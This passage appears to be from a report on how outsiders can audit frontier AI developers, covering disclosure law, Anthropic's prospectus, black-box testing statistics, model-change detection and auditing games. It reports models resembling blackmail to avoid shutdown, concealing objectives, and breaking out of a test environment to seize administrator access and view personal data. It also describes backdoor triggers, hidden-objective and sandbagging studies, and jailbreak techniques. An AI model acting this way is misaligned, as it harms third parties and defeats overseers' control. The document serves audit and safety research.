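All three laws require developers to report serious incidents, but few incidents qualify. California's definition covers deaths and injuries that result from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident without actual harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, thereby makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception.

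Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet this definition. Legislators had narrowed it during the bill's passage, so that some kinds of incident count only if someone is actually hurt.

A Californian developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. New York's limit is 72 hours, and the European Code's limits run from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public doesn't see the Californian reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office will give legislators an annual anonymised summary.

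### Anthropic's filing to go public

In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, so it had to meet much the same disclosure standard as a takeover target. It had submitted a draft confidentially in June, which gave the SEC several months to review it before the public could read it. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each the same day (Anthropic, 2026).

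Anthropic's IPO prospectus is 335 pages long, and nearly a third of it is about risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also acknowledged that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail, including to avoid being shut down.

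Some of the admissions affect how far anyone can trust a system card. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic added that its ability to measure how well its models' aims match its own "may decline as a result". A similar warning in a takeover target's accounts, that managers might become less able to count the company's stock, would alarm a bidder.

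Anthropic also reported that four of its models had already broken out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). An error during a cybersecurity test with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. An early version of one model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organisation's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had told everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

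Almazora writes that these incidents had not been public before. Investors learned about them from a securities filing. California's AI safety law probably didn't require Anthropic to report them as critical safety incidents, since by Anthropic's account nobody was hurt and the models weren't trying to deceive their developer.

Readers disagreed about how frank the prospectus was. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of such filings. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Anthropic had played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misbehaviour by its models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Both could be right. A company can easily publish a long list of possible disasters without probabilities, and doing so protects it from shareholders who might later complain that nobody warned them. A statement that a model spent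 hours inside someone else's computers is more informative, because a court could establish whether it was true.

The law encourages statements of that kind. American courts have found that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement, whose main part is the prospectus, contains a false statement of an important fact. They can also sue if it omits a fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled by the rest. They don't have to show that Anthropic meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that handled the sale are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

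The damages are much larger than the penalties under SB 53. Buyers can claim the fall in the value of their shares, up to the offer price, though Anthropic can reduce the damages by proving that the price fell for other reasons. If 980 million shares priced at $83 fell by 1%, the loss would be about $813 million, over 800 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

Securities law still leaves an auditor with large gaps. Accountants audit a developer's financial statements but not its claims about models. Much of what a developer says about model risk is opinion, and the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can be liable, however, if it omits facts about the basis for its opinion and the omission makes the opinion misleading. For example, a developer that said it was confident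 in its safeguards might be liable if it had hardly tested them.

A fact also has to matter to investors before section 11 applies. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks*, argues that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but not to everyone else. These risks overlap when injured people can sue or customers leave, but a harm spread thinly over the public might never affect the share price. Chakravorti also notes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Liability makes a developer's statements more reliable, but it may also lead the developer to make fewer of them.

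### What silence means

An outsider also has to interpret what a developer leaves out. If a system card gives no result for a test of whether the model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the developer may have withheld a bad result or may never have run the test.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that outsiders should assume the worst about a firm that withholds information they know it has. For example, suppose every developer runs the same safety test and gets a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. A developer can publish its true score or say nothing, but it can't publish a false one. If outsiders assumed that a silent developer had scored 50, the average, every developer that scored more than 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those that scored between 25 and 50 would publish too. The average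 among the silent developers would fall to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, until only those that scored 0 had nothing to gain by publishing.

Readers can infer bad results from a developer's silence only if developers can't lie, so penalties for false statements matter even when readers are looking at what was left out. Developers must also have no other reason to withhold results, but in practice they may have a good one, such as keeping a result from criminals or competitors. And readers have to be suspicious enough. When Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested a version of this disclosure game in a laboratory, people with poor numbers often kept quiet, and readers guessed that the hidden numbers were higher than they really were. Subjects in Charness and Levin's card experiment made much the same mistake when they failed to work out what another event implied about a hidden value.

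Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 what happens when outsiders don't know whether the firm has the information at all. Let p be the probability that a developer has run the test, and x the score with which outsiders credit a silent developer. A developer that has run the test publishes its score if it is above x and keeps quiet if it is below. The silent developers are then a mixture. A fraction 1 − p of all developers never ran the test, and their models would average 50. A further fraction px/100 ran it and scored below x, and they average x/2. Outsiders judge silent developers correctly on average only when x is the average of the whole mixture:

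x = [50(1 − p) + (px/100)(x/2)] / [(1 − p) + px/100]

Solving this for x gives:

x = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If 75% of developers run the test, x is about 33. Out of 100 developers, 25 don't run it and another 25 run it and score below 33. All 50 stay silent, and outsiders can't tell which half are hiding a bad result. As p approaches 100%, x falls to zero and silence becomes as damning as Grossman and Milgrom thought. But even if outsiders are 99% sure that a developer ran the test, the developer can still hide any score below 9.

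Which of these arguments applies to a frontier developer depends on the test. Under SB 53, large developers must summarise the results of the risk assessments that their own frameworks call for. If one of those results is missing, outsiders can reasonably suspect bad news. But the developer writes the framework, and if it doesn't call for a test, outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer found something bad or never looked. A marked redaction is more informative than a plain gap, because a Californian developer that cuts something from a required document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, so readers learn that the material exists.

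A developer may also choose not to run a test if it fears a bad result that would be hard to hide. It can then truthfully say that it has no such result. A takeover target can't avoid its own figures this way, because the law requires it to produce accounts every year. An outsider who can't get a developer's test results should therefore ask for a list of the tests it ran. The list would reveal few secrets, and a false one might break California's ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

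### Models used only inside the company

An outsider who doubts a system card can at least query the released model. If a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders can't query it, and it may not have a system card.

In California, a developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others, and giving an outside tester access doesn't count. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only officials with a specific need to know may read these summaries. According to the Assembly Committee, legislators removed the assessments from public view in response to the bill's opponents. The European report on a model is due when the model goes on the market, so a model used only by its developer may never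 have one.

Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, according to passages Nolan quotes from the prospectus. Anthropic warned that a misbehaving model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, which Anthropic believes it must do to keep up with its rivals. A fault in an internal model could therefore reach the public through its successors without any outsider having had a chance to test the original model. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer.

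Outsiders' best source of information about such a model may be the people who work with it. SB 53 protects employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not extend that protection to contractors, or to employees who tell an outside auditor instead.

### What an outsider can measure alone

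Some facts about a developer are hard to hide. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that it requires large buildings full of chips, and the equipment that cools the chips is visible from space.

Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of data centres. Its researchers count the cooling units and use their number and size to estimate roughly how much heat they can remove. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so this also tells them roughly how much power it can draw. They check the result against building permits and company announcements, then use the power needs of the likely chips to estimate how many the site can hold. In November 2025, Epoch projected that a site built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would reach a gigawatt of power during 2026, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

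An outsider can use such an estimate to judge whether a site is large enough to train a model covered by SB 53, which applies at 10²⁶ operations. Suppose each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, and performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A one-gigawatt site could then run 500,000 chips, which would perform 5 × 10²⁰ operations a second and reach the threshold in about 2.3 days. Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of five, the outsider could be confident that the site was large enough.

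The same images can't show whether the developer has trained such a model. The chips may be used to answer customers' questions instead, or several smaller projects may share them. The cooling units may include spares, and a finished building may not have its chips yet. An outsider can sometimes check the estimate against a securities filing. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed $750 billion in computing commitments, but a commitment can cover many years of computing capacity not yet built, and it doesn't show how much will go into training.

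## What can an outsider establish by querying a released model?

Anyone with an account can use a released model, whereas satellite images show only a developer's buildings. An outsider can send the model a question, read the answer, change one word and send it again, thousands of times. No hostile bidder can do this with a company. If the comparison with takeovers holds, the outsider's disadvantage should be smallest when querying a released model.

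Most testers query a model through an API, an interface that lets a program submit requests automatically, with fees based on volume. Most outside researchers have no deeper access, so most of their findings are limited to what they can learn by querying.

### Abilities, rates and differences

Outsiders are well placed to refute a claim that a model can't do something, because one answer from the model is sometimes enough. If the model writes an attack on a piece of software, for example, the auditor only has to run it on a test machine to confirm that it works. The developer can then argue that the ability is rare or harmless, but not that the model lacks it.

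An auditor can estimate how often a model fails by sending it a set of requests and counting the failures. If the model fails on 20 out of 10,000, the estimated rate is 0.2%, and allowing for chance, the true rate for requests of that kind is probably between 0.12% and 0.31%.

Auditors can measure differences between groups by sending matched requests, such as the same loan application under two names. Suppose a model rejects 10% of applicants with one kind of name and 12% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an auditor needs about 16 × p(1 − p)/d² requests per group, where p is the average rejection rate and d is the difference between the two rates. Here that is about 3,900 requests per group, far more than a human loan officer could review without noticing the repetition.

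More queries won't settle which differences are unfair, though. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* recounts a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups.

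Both can be right, as some invented figures show. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. A tool flags 500 people in A and 200 in B, and 60% of those it flags in each group go on to reoffend. The tool is fair by the developer's standard, but it has wrongly flagged 200 of the 500 people in A who won't reoffend, or 40%, and only 80 of the 800 in B, or 10%. An auditor has to choose a measure of fairness before interpreting the numbers.

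Outsiders can't easily check a developer's published score by querying the model. Suppose a system card reports that a model refused 80% of 500 dangerous requests, which the developer keeps secret. An outsider writes 500 similar requests, and the model refuses 76%. Chance alone can produce a gap of about five percentage points between samples of this size, so the result doesn't show that the published score is wrong. If the model refuses only 50%, the gap is too large to attribute to chance, but it could come from differences in the requests, the settings or the model version rather than from dishonesty by the developer.

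Outsiders usually can't confirm that the model they are querying is the version described in the developer's published test results. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their own models and found that none provides a way to check. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers can call versions named by date, and the card doesn't specify which of those it describes. Only Anthropic names a fixed version that customers can also call. But some of its scores for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards, so an outsider couldn't expect to reproduce them on the released model.

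### What a clean result leaves open

If an auditor sends 10,000 requests and the model never fails, the true failure rate could still be above zero. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of requests, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate still possible is then the one for which:

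(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a model that completes 10,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. A popular model may answer 100 million requests in a short time, and at that failure rate it would fail on 30,000 of them.

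Some failures occur only when the input contains an unusual feature, called a trigger. If one request in a million contains the trigger, an auditor who sends 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of including it at least once (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000). The trigger would still appear about 100 times in 100 million uses.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures at that rate in 100 million uses | Chance of meeting a one-in-a-million trigger |
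|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10 million | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 | 1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 | 95% |

The top row matters for models that work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. An auditor can ask a chatbot 10,000 questions in an afternoon, but may manage only 30 runs of a task that takes the model several hours. Even if the model behaves well in all 30, it could still misbehave in one run out of ten.

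These figures are for random requests, and attackers don't choose requests at random. If somebody has planted a secret phrase that makes a model misbehave, ordinary users will probably never type it, but whoever planted it can type it every time. Auditors therefore also search for failures deliberately, by rewording requests and building on whatever nearly worked. This finds more failures, but the share of attempts that succeed doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

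A clean result is even weaker evidence when the auditor is testing what a model is able to do. A model that never produces a working attack may be unable to write one, may be refusing, or may not have been given the right prompt. An outsider can only try more prompts, while an auditor with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing and test it again.

### Test questions and real ones

The rule of three applies only if the test requests resemble the ones the model gets in real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are in a language the auditor left out, and the model fails on 5% of those. The auditor sees no failures in 10,000 trials and concludes there would be at most 30,000 in 100 million uses, but the model would fail 50,000 times.

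A developer can draw its test requests from its own logs, but an outsider has to use a substitute. One is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free use of a chatbot. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by TokenRhythm Technologies, took some of its test prompts from WildChat. People who chat for free on a research site are unlikely to ask for the same things as a bank that runs a model on its customers' files. Unlike the developer, the auditor doesn't know what the bank asks for, so even in ordinary use the auditor is less certain how the model behaves.

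The trials also have to be independent. Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions 100 times each. If the model either always fails on a given question or never does, those 10,000 requests amount to only 100 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, not 0.03%. Finally, the model has to respond to the test as it would to any other request, which is doubtful for models that can recognise when someone is testing them.

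### Is it still the same model?

An auditor who queries a model by name can't be sure which model is answering. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers update a model's weights, safety policies and infrastructure while its address stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which repeatedly changed the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months.

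A model's behaviour can change without any change to its weights. In 2025, the chatbot Grok behaved differently for users of X on three occasions because someone had changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third.

Companies other than the developer also sell access to many models, especially those with published weights, and they can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that didn't match Meta's published weights.

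The cheapest way to detect a change in a model uses the probabilities that some services return with each answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a model the single letter "x", asked for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between requests even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the service processes each request together with other customers' requests, so the researchers averaged the numbers from many replies and compared the averages from two periods. The method could detect a single step of extra training in small models that they had altered themselves. Checking a service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for a method that compares whole answers.

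Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They couldn't confirm any of the 37. They had previously asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two refused to give details and two didn't reply.

They observed 19 services run by OpenAI for a combined 6.9 years and found no changes. The rule of three also works for events over time, with years in place of trials. Zero changes in 6.9 years is consistent with a rate of up to 3/6.9 changes a year per service, or one about every two years and four months.

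Fewer than a quarter of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, returned probabilities. For the others, outsiders need methods that work from text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses "border inputs", prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to pick either of two next words, so even a tiny change to the model noticeably alters how often it picks each one. The paper reports tests of the method on 131 services and a cost one-thirtieth that of the alternatives.

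To identify a model rather than just detect a change, Bruckner asked 165 models, in four languages, for answers such as a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own most common answers. Bruckner collected the answers several times and measured how much their pattern differed between sources. With the threshold set so that false alarms and missed impostors were equally common, the error rate was about 11% with about 120 one-word answers and 7.3% with the full set of questions.

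A provider may also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to catch. Honest providers add to the difficulty by running the same model with different settings, such as a higher "temperature", which makes its choice of words less predictable. *API-TAIL* separates the two by scoring how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

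Here s measures how improbable each token is under the advertised model, H is the average value of s when that model chooses the token at that point itself, and σ² is the variance. Changing the settings shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the method first finds the temperature at which the whole batch looks normal. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If one request in ten goes to another model, a few answers should stand out at any temperature.

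With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the method wrongly flagged an honest provider at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model answered a tenth of the requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. In one case, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests; the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with its usual settings.

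These methods are less useful against an uncooperative frontier developer than against a dishonest reseller. API-TAIL requires the weights of the advertised model. Bruckner's method requires a trusted copy to compare against, and Bruckner suggests using the developer's own service. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer has no such copy and can only compare the model with its own past behaviour. Bruckner also had to leave out models that always reason privately before they answer, which rules out some of the strongest ones.

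A provider that wanted to cheat could try to recognise the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that it could send unusual queries to the genuine model and ordinary users' queries to the substitute. Hourly requests consisting of the letter "x" would be easy to spot. Bruckner's questions are harder to spot, since ordinary users also ask chatbots to pick a number.

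Providers can change a model without notice, so an outsider needs to record when each finding was true. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* advises investigators without inside access to keep the full text of their queries and answers, with the times and the version name. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the conditions they depend on and to lapse automatically when one fails. An outsider could do something similar by recording a model's fingerprint on the day of the audit and checking it every hour afterwards. If the fingerprint changed, somebody should repeat the tests, though the change wouldn't show that the findings were wrong.

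### What outputs reveal about how a model was made

An outsider can also use a model's answers to work out facts that the developer hasn't published. Some of the best-known work concerns size. To choose the next token, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed table, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every set of 100,000 scores is a mixture of the same 4,000 patterns. An outsider who collects enough sets can find the length of the list, known as the model's width, by calculating how many independent patterns the sets contain.

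In 2024, two groups of researchers measured the widths of language models by querying them. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to find widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the method harder to use.

Knowing a model's width only narrows down its size, because this method doesn't reveal the number of layers. A standard design has roughly 12 × layers × width² weights, so a width of 4,096 would mean about 6.4 billion weights with 32 layers, or 16 billion with 80. Many recent models also use only part of their weights for each token, so their total could be many times higher than this formula gives.

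A more recent approach tries to identify the family a model belongs to. Bruckner found that models from the same family tend to favour the same answers, and used this to identify the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. One company's flagship model, sold under its own brand, gave answers that Bruckner couldn't distinguish from those of an openly available Qwen model from Alibaba. If that company did build its product on Qwen, an outsider recovered asymmetric information for a few cents. Similar answers don't prove that it did, though, because the two companies could have trained on similar material.

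The most convincing evidence that a text was in a model's training data is that the model can reproduce a long passage of it word for word. In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to output thousands of passages from its training data, partly by telling it to repeat a single word forever. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards. They recovered about 77% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3 without having to get around safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 4% and then refused to continue.

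Extracting 96% of the book from Anthropic's model shows that the text was in the training data in some form, but not where Anthropic got it. Extracting only 4% from GPT-4.1 shows much less, because the model may have memorized the rest but refuse to reproduce it.

It is much harder to show that a model was trained on a text it can't reproduce. An outsider might find that the model assigns unusually high probability to an article, but the article may just be written in a predictable style. To rule this out, the outsider would need to know what probability the same model would have assigned if it hadn't been trained on the article, and nobody can measure that without training a second model.

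A publisher who plans ahead can test whether a later model was trained on its website. The publisher writes 1,000 nonsense sentences of the same type, posts one chosen at random, and keeps the other 999 private. If the model was not trained on the posted sentence, there is a one in 1,000 chance that it will assign that sentence the highest probability of the set. The test requires the model's word probabilities and works only for text that somebody marked before training began.

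### Cost, safeguards and permission

An auditor has to send 3 million requests to have a 95% chance of hitting a trigger that occurs in one request in a million. Chauvin and colleagues priced GPT-4.1 at $3 per million tokens of input and $12 per million of output. If each request used 100 tokens of input and 500 of output, the requests would cost about $19,000, not including the cost of checking the answers. Rate limits, which cap how much each customer can send in a given time, could stretch the work over weeks. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) found in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection offered researchers subsidised access, but each developer decided who got it.

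An outsider usually tests the model together with whatever the provider has put around it. When a request for help with a weapon is refused, the refusal may have come from the model or from a separate filter that blocked the request before it reached the model. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so testers using the two services could reach different conclusions about the same model. The source of a refusal matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know what the model could do for somebody who got past the filter, though not to one who wants to know whether the product is safe for ordinary customers.

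A developer can stop an auditor from querying its model by closing the auditor's account, whereas a target's board can't stop a hostile bidder from reading its published financial statements. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that ban competing uses in language broad enough to cover it. Cohere, which they ranked second for transparency, explicitly prohibits benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause about competing products, and benchmarking was one of Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports.

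Safety testers also break rules against harmful content, because they can only find out whether a model will produce it by asking for it. Harrington and Vermeulen observe that a developer monitoring its traffic can't easily tell them apart from real attackers. They report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund after researchers tested whether it would copy protected images.

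Querying a model carries less legal risk than it once seemed to, at least in America, but some risk remains. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to information don't exceed their access by using it for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen think that someone who gets a model to give a forbidden answer through an ordinary account has arguably only broken the terms of service, although the law remains unclear.

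In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for reporting security flaws, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). A test for racial bias, for example, isn't obviously a search for a security flaw.

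Researchers also asked for an exemption from the American law against circumventing copyright protections. The Library of Congress refused in October 2024, after the Copyright Office concluded that the obstacles came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms. The Library reviews these exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

Some companies have promised not to sue good-faith testers, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. Many of these promises cover security flaws but not other kinds of dangerous behaviour, and some let the company decide what counts as good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* quotes terms in which Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision.

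HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith testers, and to support them if someone else does. It covers tests specific to AI, such as looking for unintended outputs and ways around a model's safeguards. HackerOne has a separate, older safe harbour for ordinary security research, and companies can adopt either or both. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the company that owns the system shouldn't decide alone whether a test was in good faith, and it can't withdraw protection afterwards. But each company chooses whether to join and which of its systems testers may examine. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond when CyberScoop asked for comment.

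The European Code of Practice also covers account bans. Developers that sign it promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and they can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days. But the promise applies to evaluators the developer has accepted under its own published criteria, so it doesn't clearly protect an outsider who tests a model uninvited.

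Proposals to fill this gap come with conditions. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established best practices, so that a safe harbour doesn't excuse careless or harmful work. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect non-commercial benchmarking by testers who publish their methods and notify the provider. If the notice came before the test, the developer could prepare for it, and the auditor would lose one of the few advantages of testing without the developer's cooperation.

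## How much more do auditors find with inside access?

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms for businesses and regulators, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. Since then, several research groups have given auditors different levels of access to the same models and compared what the auditors found.

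### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testers have to guess which of a model's countless inputs matter. Testers tend to miss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave. A model may also pass a statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer. And a tester who finds a failure from outside can't tell which part of the system caused it, so the failure is harder to fix.

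With the weights, an auditor can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the output, and use this to search for prompts that make the model fail. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, without having the weights of either model. They searched on an openly available model, and the same prompts worked on the closed ones. An outsider can therefore get some of the benefit of inside access by using the weights of a different model.

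Inside access may also help an auditor show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its opinions to please conservative or liberal users. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect replies and look for pandering. Access to the model's internal activity also lets the auditor train a classifier to predict the user's politics from that activity. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, and so can't pander to them. This is stronger evidence than a large number of replies that show no pandering, though a better classifier might still succeed.

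Documents and data help an auditor decide what to test. For instance, if the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one social group, the auditor knows which biases to look for. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) makes a similar case for European rules and compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

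O'Neil replies that her company checks how an algorithm treated actual people, using all the historical data it can get, rather than guessing at inputs. The data comes either from the company that uses the algorithm or through a regulator that insists on it. If an algorithm consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't care what its reasoning looks like. She thinks that explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense" and that even the programmers don't really understand what they have built.

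O'Neil accepts that a black-box auditor can't trace a fault to its source or say how to fix it, but thinks those tasks are an engineer's job. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the ones that can be fixed.

This is convincing for the harms O'Neil examines. If an algorithm decides which patients get extra care, an auditor can check the records to see whether Black patients got less of it, without needing the weights. Records are much less useful for a harm that hasn't happened yet. An auditor needs to know whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon before anyone has used it that way. O'Neil's point about conflicts of interest is a reason to stop auditors from selling repairs, but not to stop them from looking inside a model to find out whether it is dangerous.

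O'Neil's audits also depend on more cooperation than the term "black-box" suggests. They use records of how a system treated its users, which are close to what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. O'Neil gets these records because the company agrees to share them or a regulator forces it to. An outside auditor has neither the records nor the model's weights if the developer won't cooperate.

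### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game", in which teams searched a model for a fault the researchers had planted. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the researchers gave the model 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score another model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The model's hidden objective was to exploit reward models for higher scores, and the researchers then trained it to conceal this objective.

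*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an API failed.

Casper and colleagues would expect this result, but it rests on one team's failure, and other people might have succeeded with the same access. It also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data explain the other team's success, since that team had both.

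Later work suggests that either can help. *Diff Mining* looks for the words whose probabilities change most when a model goes through extra training. For the model with the hidden objective, these words included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the 52 beliefs. An auditor can use this method without reading the training data, but needs word probabilities from the model before and after the extra training, which an outsider rarely has.

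*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested whether AI auditors could detect models that someone had retrained to misbehave. Reading the retraining data was one of the most useful single forms of access. In some cases the data contained a secret trigger, which an auditor who has read it can test with a single request, while an outsider might need millions of random requests to find it. The data was less useful when it contained few harmful examples or when each one looked innocent on its own. Querying the model helped most when the auditor also had the data.

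### Fifty-six models and an AI auditor

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team examined ten models, some of which underperformed on purpose. The researchers concluded that they couldn't estimate detection rates from so few attempts.

Sheshadri and colleagues got around this by using an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on example conversations or on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained two copies of each model not to confess, each by a different method, which made 56 models in all.

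The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times for each combination of tested model and tool.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
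|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Black-box: the model continues a piece of raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Black-box: the model writes the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Black-box: the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Black-box: any one of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
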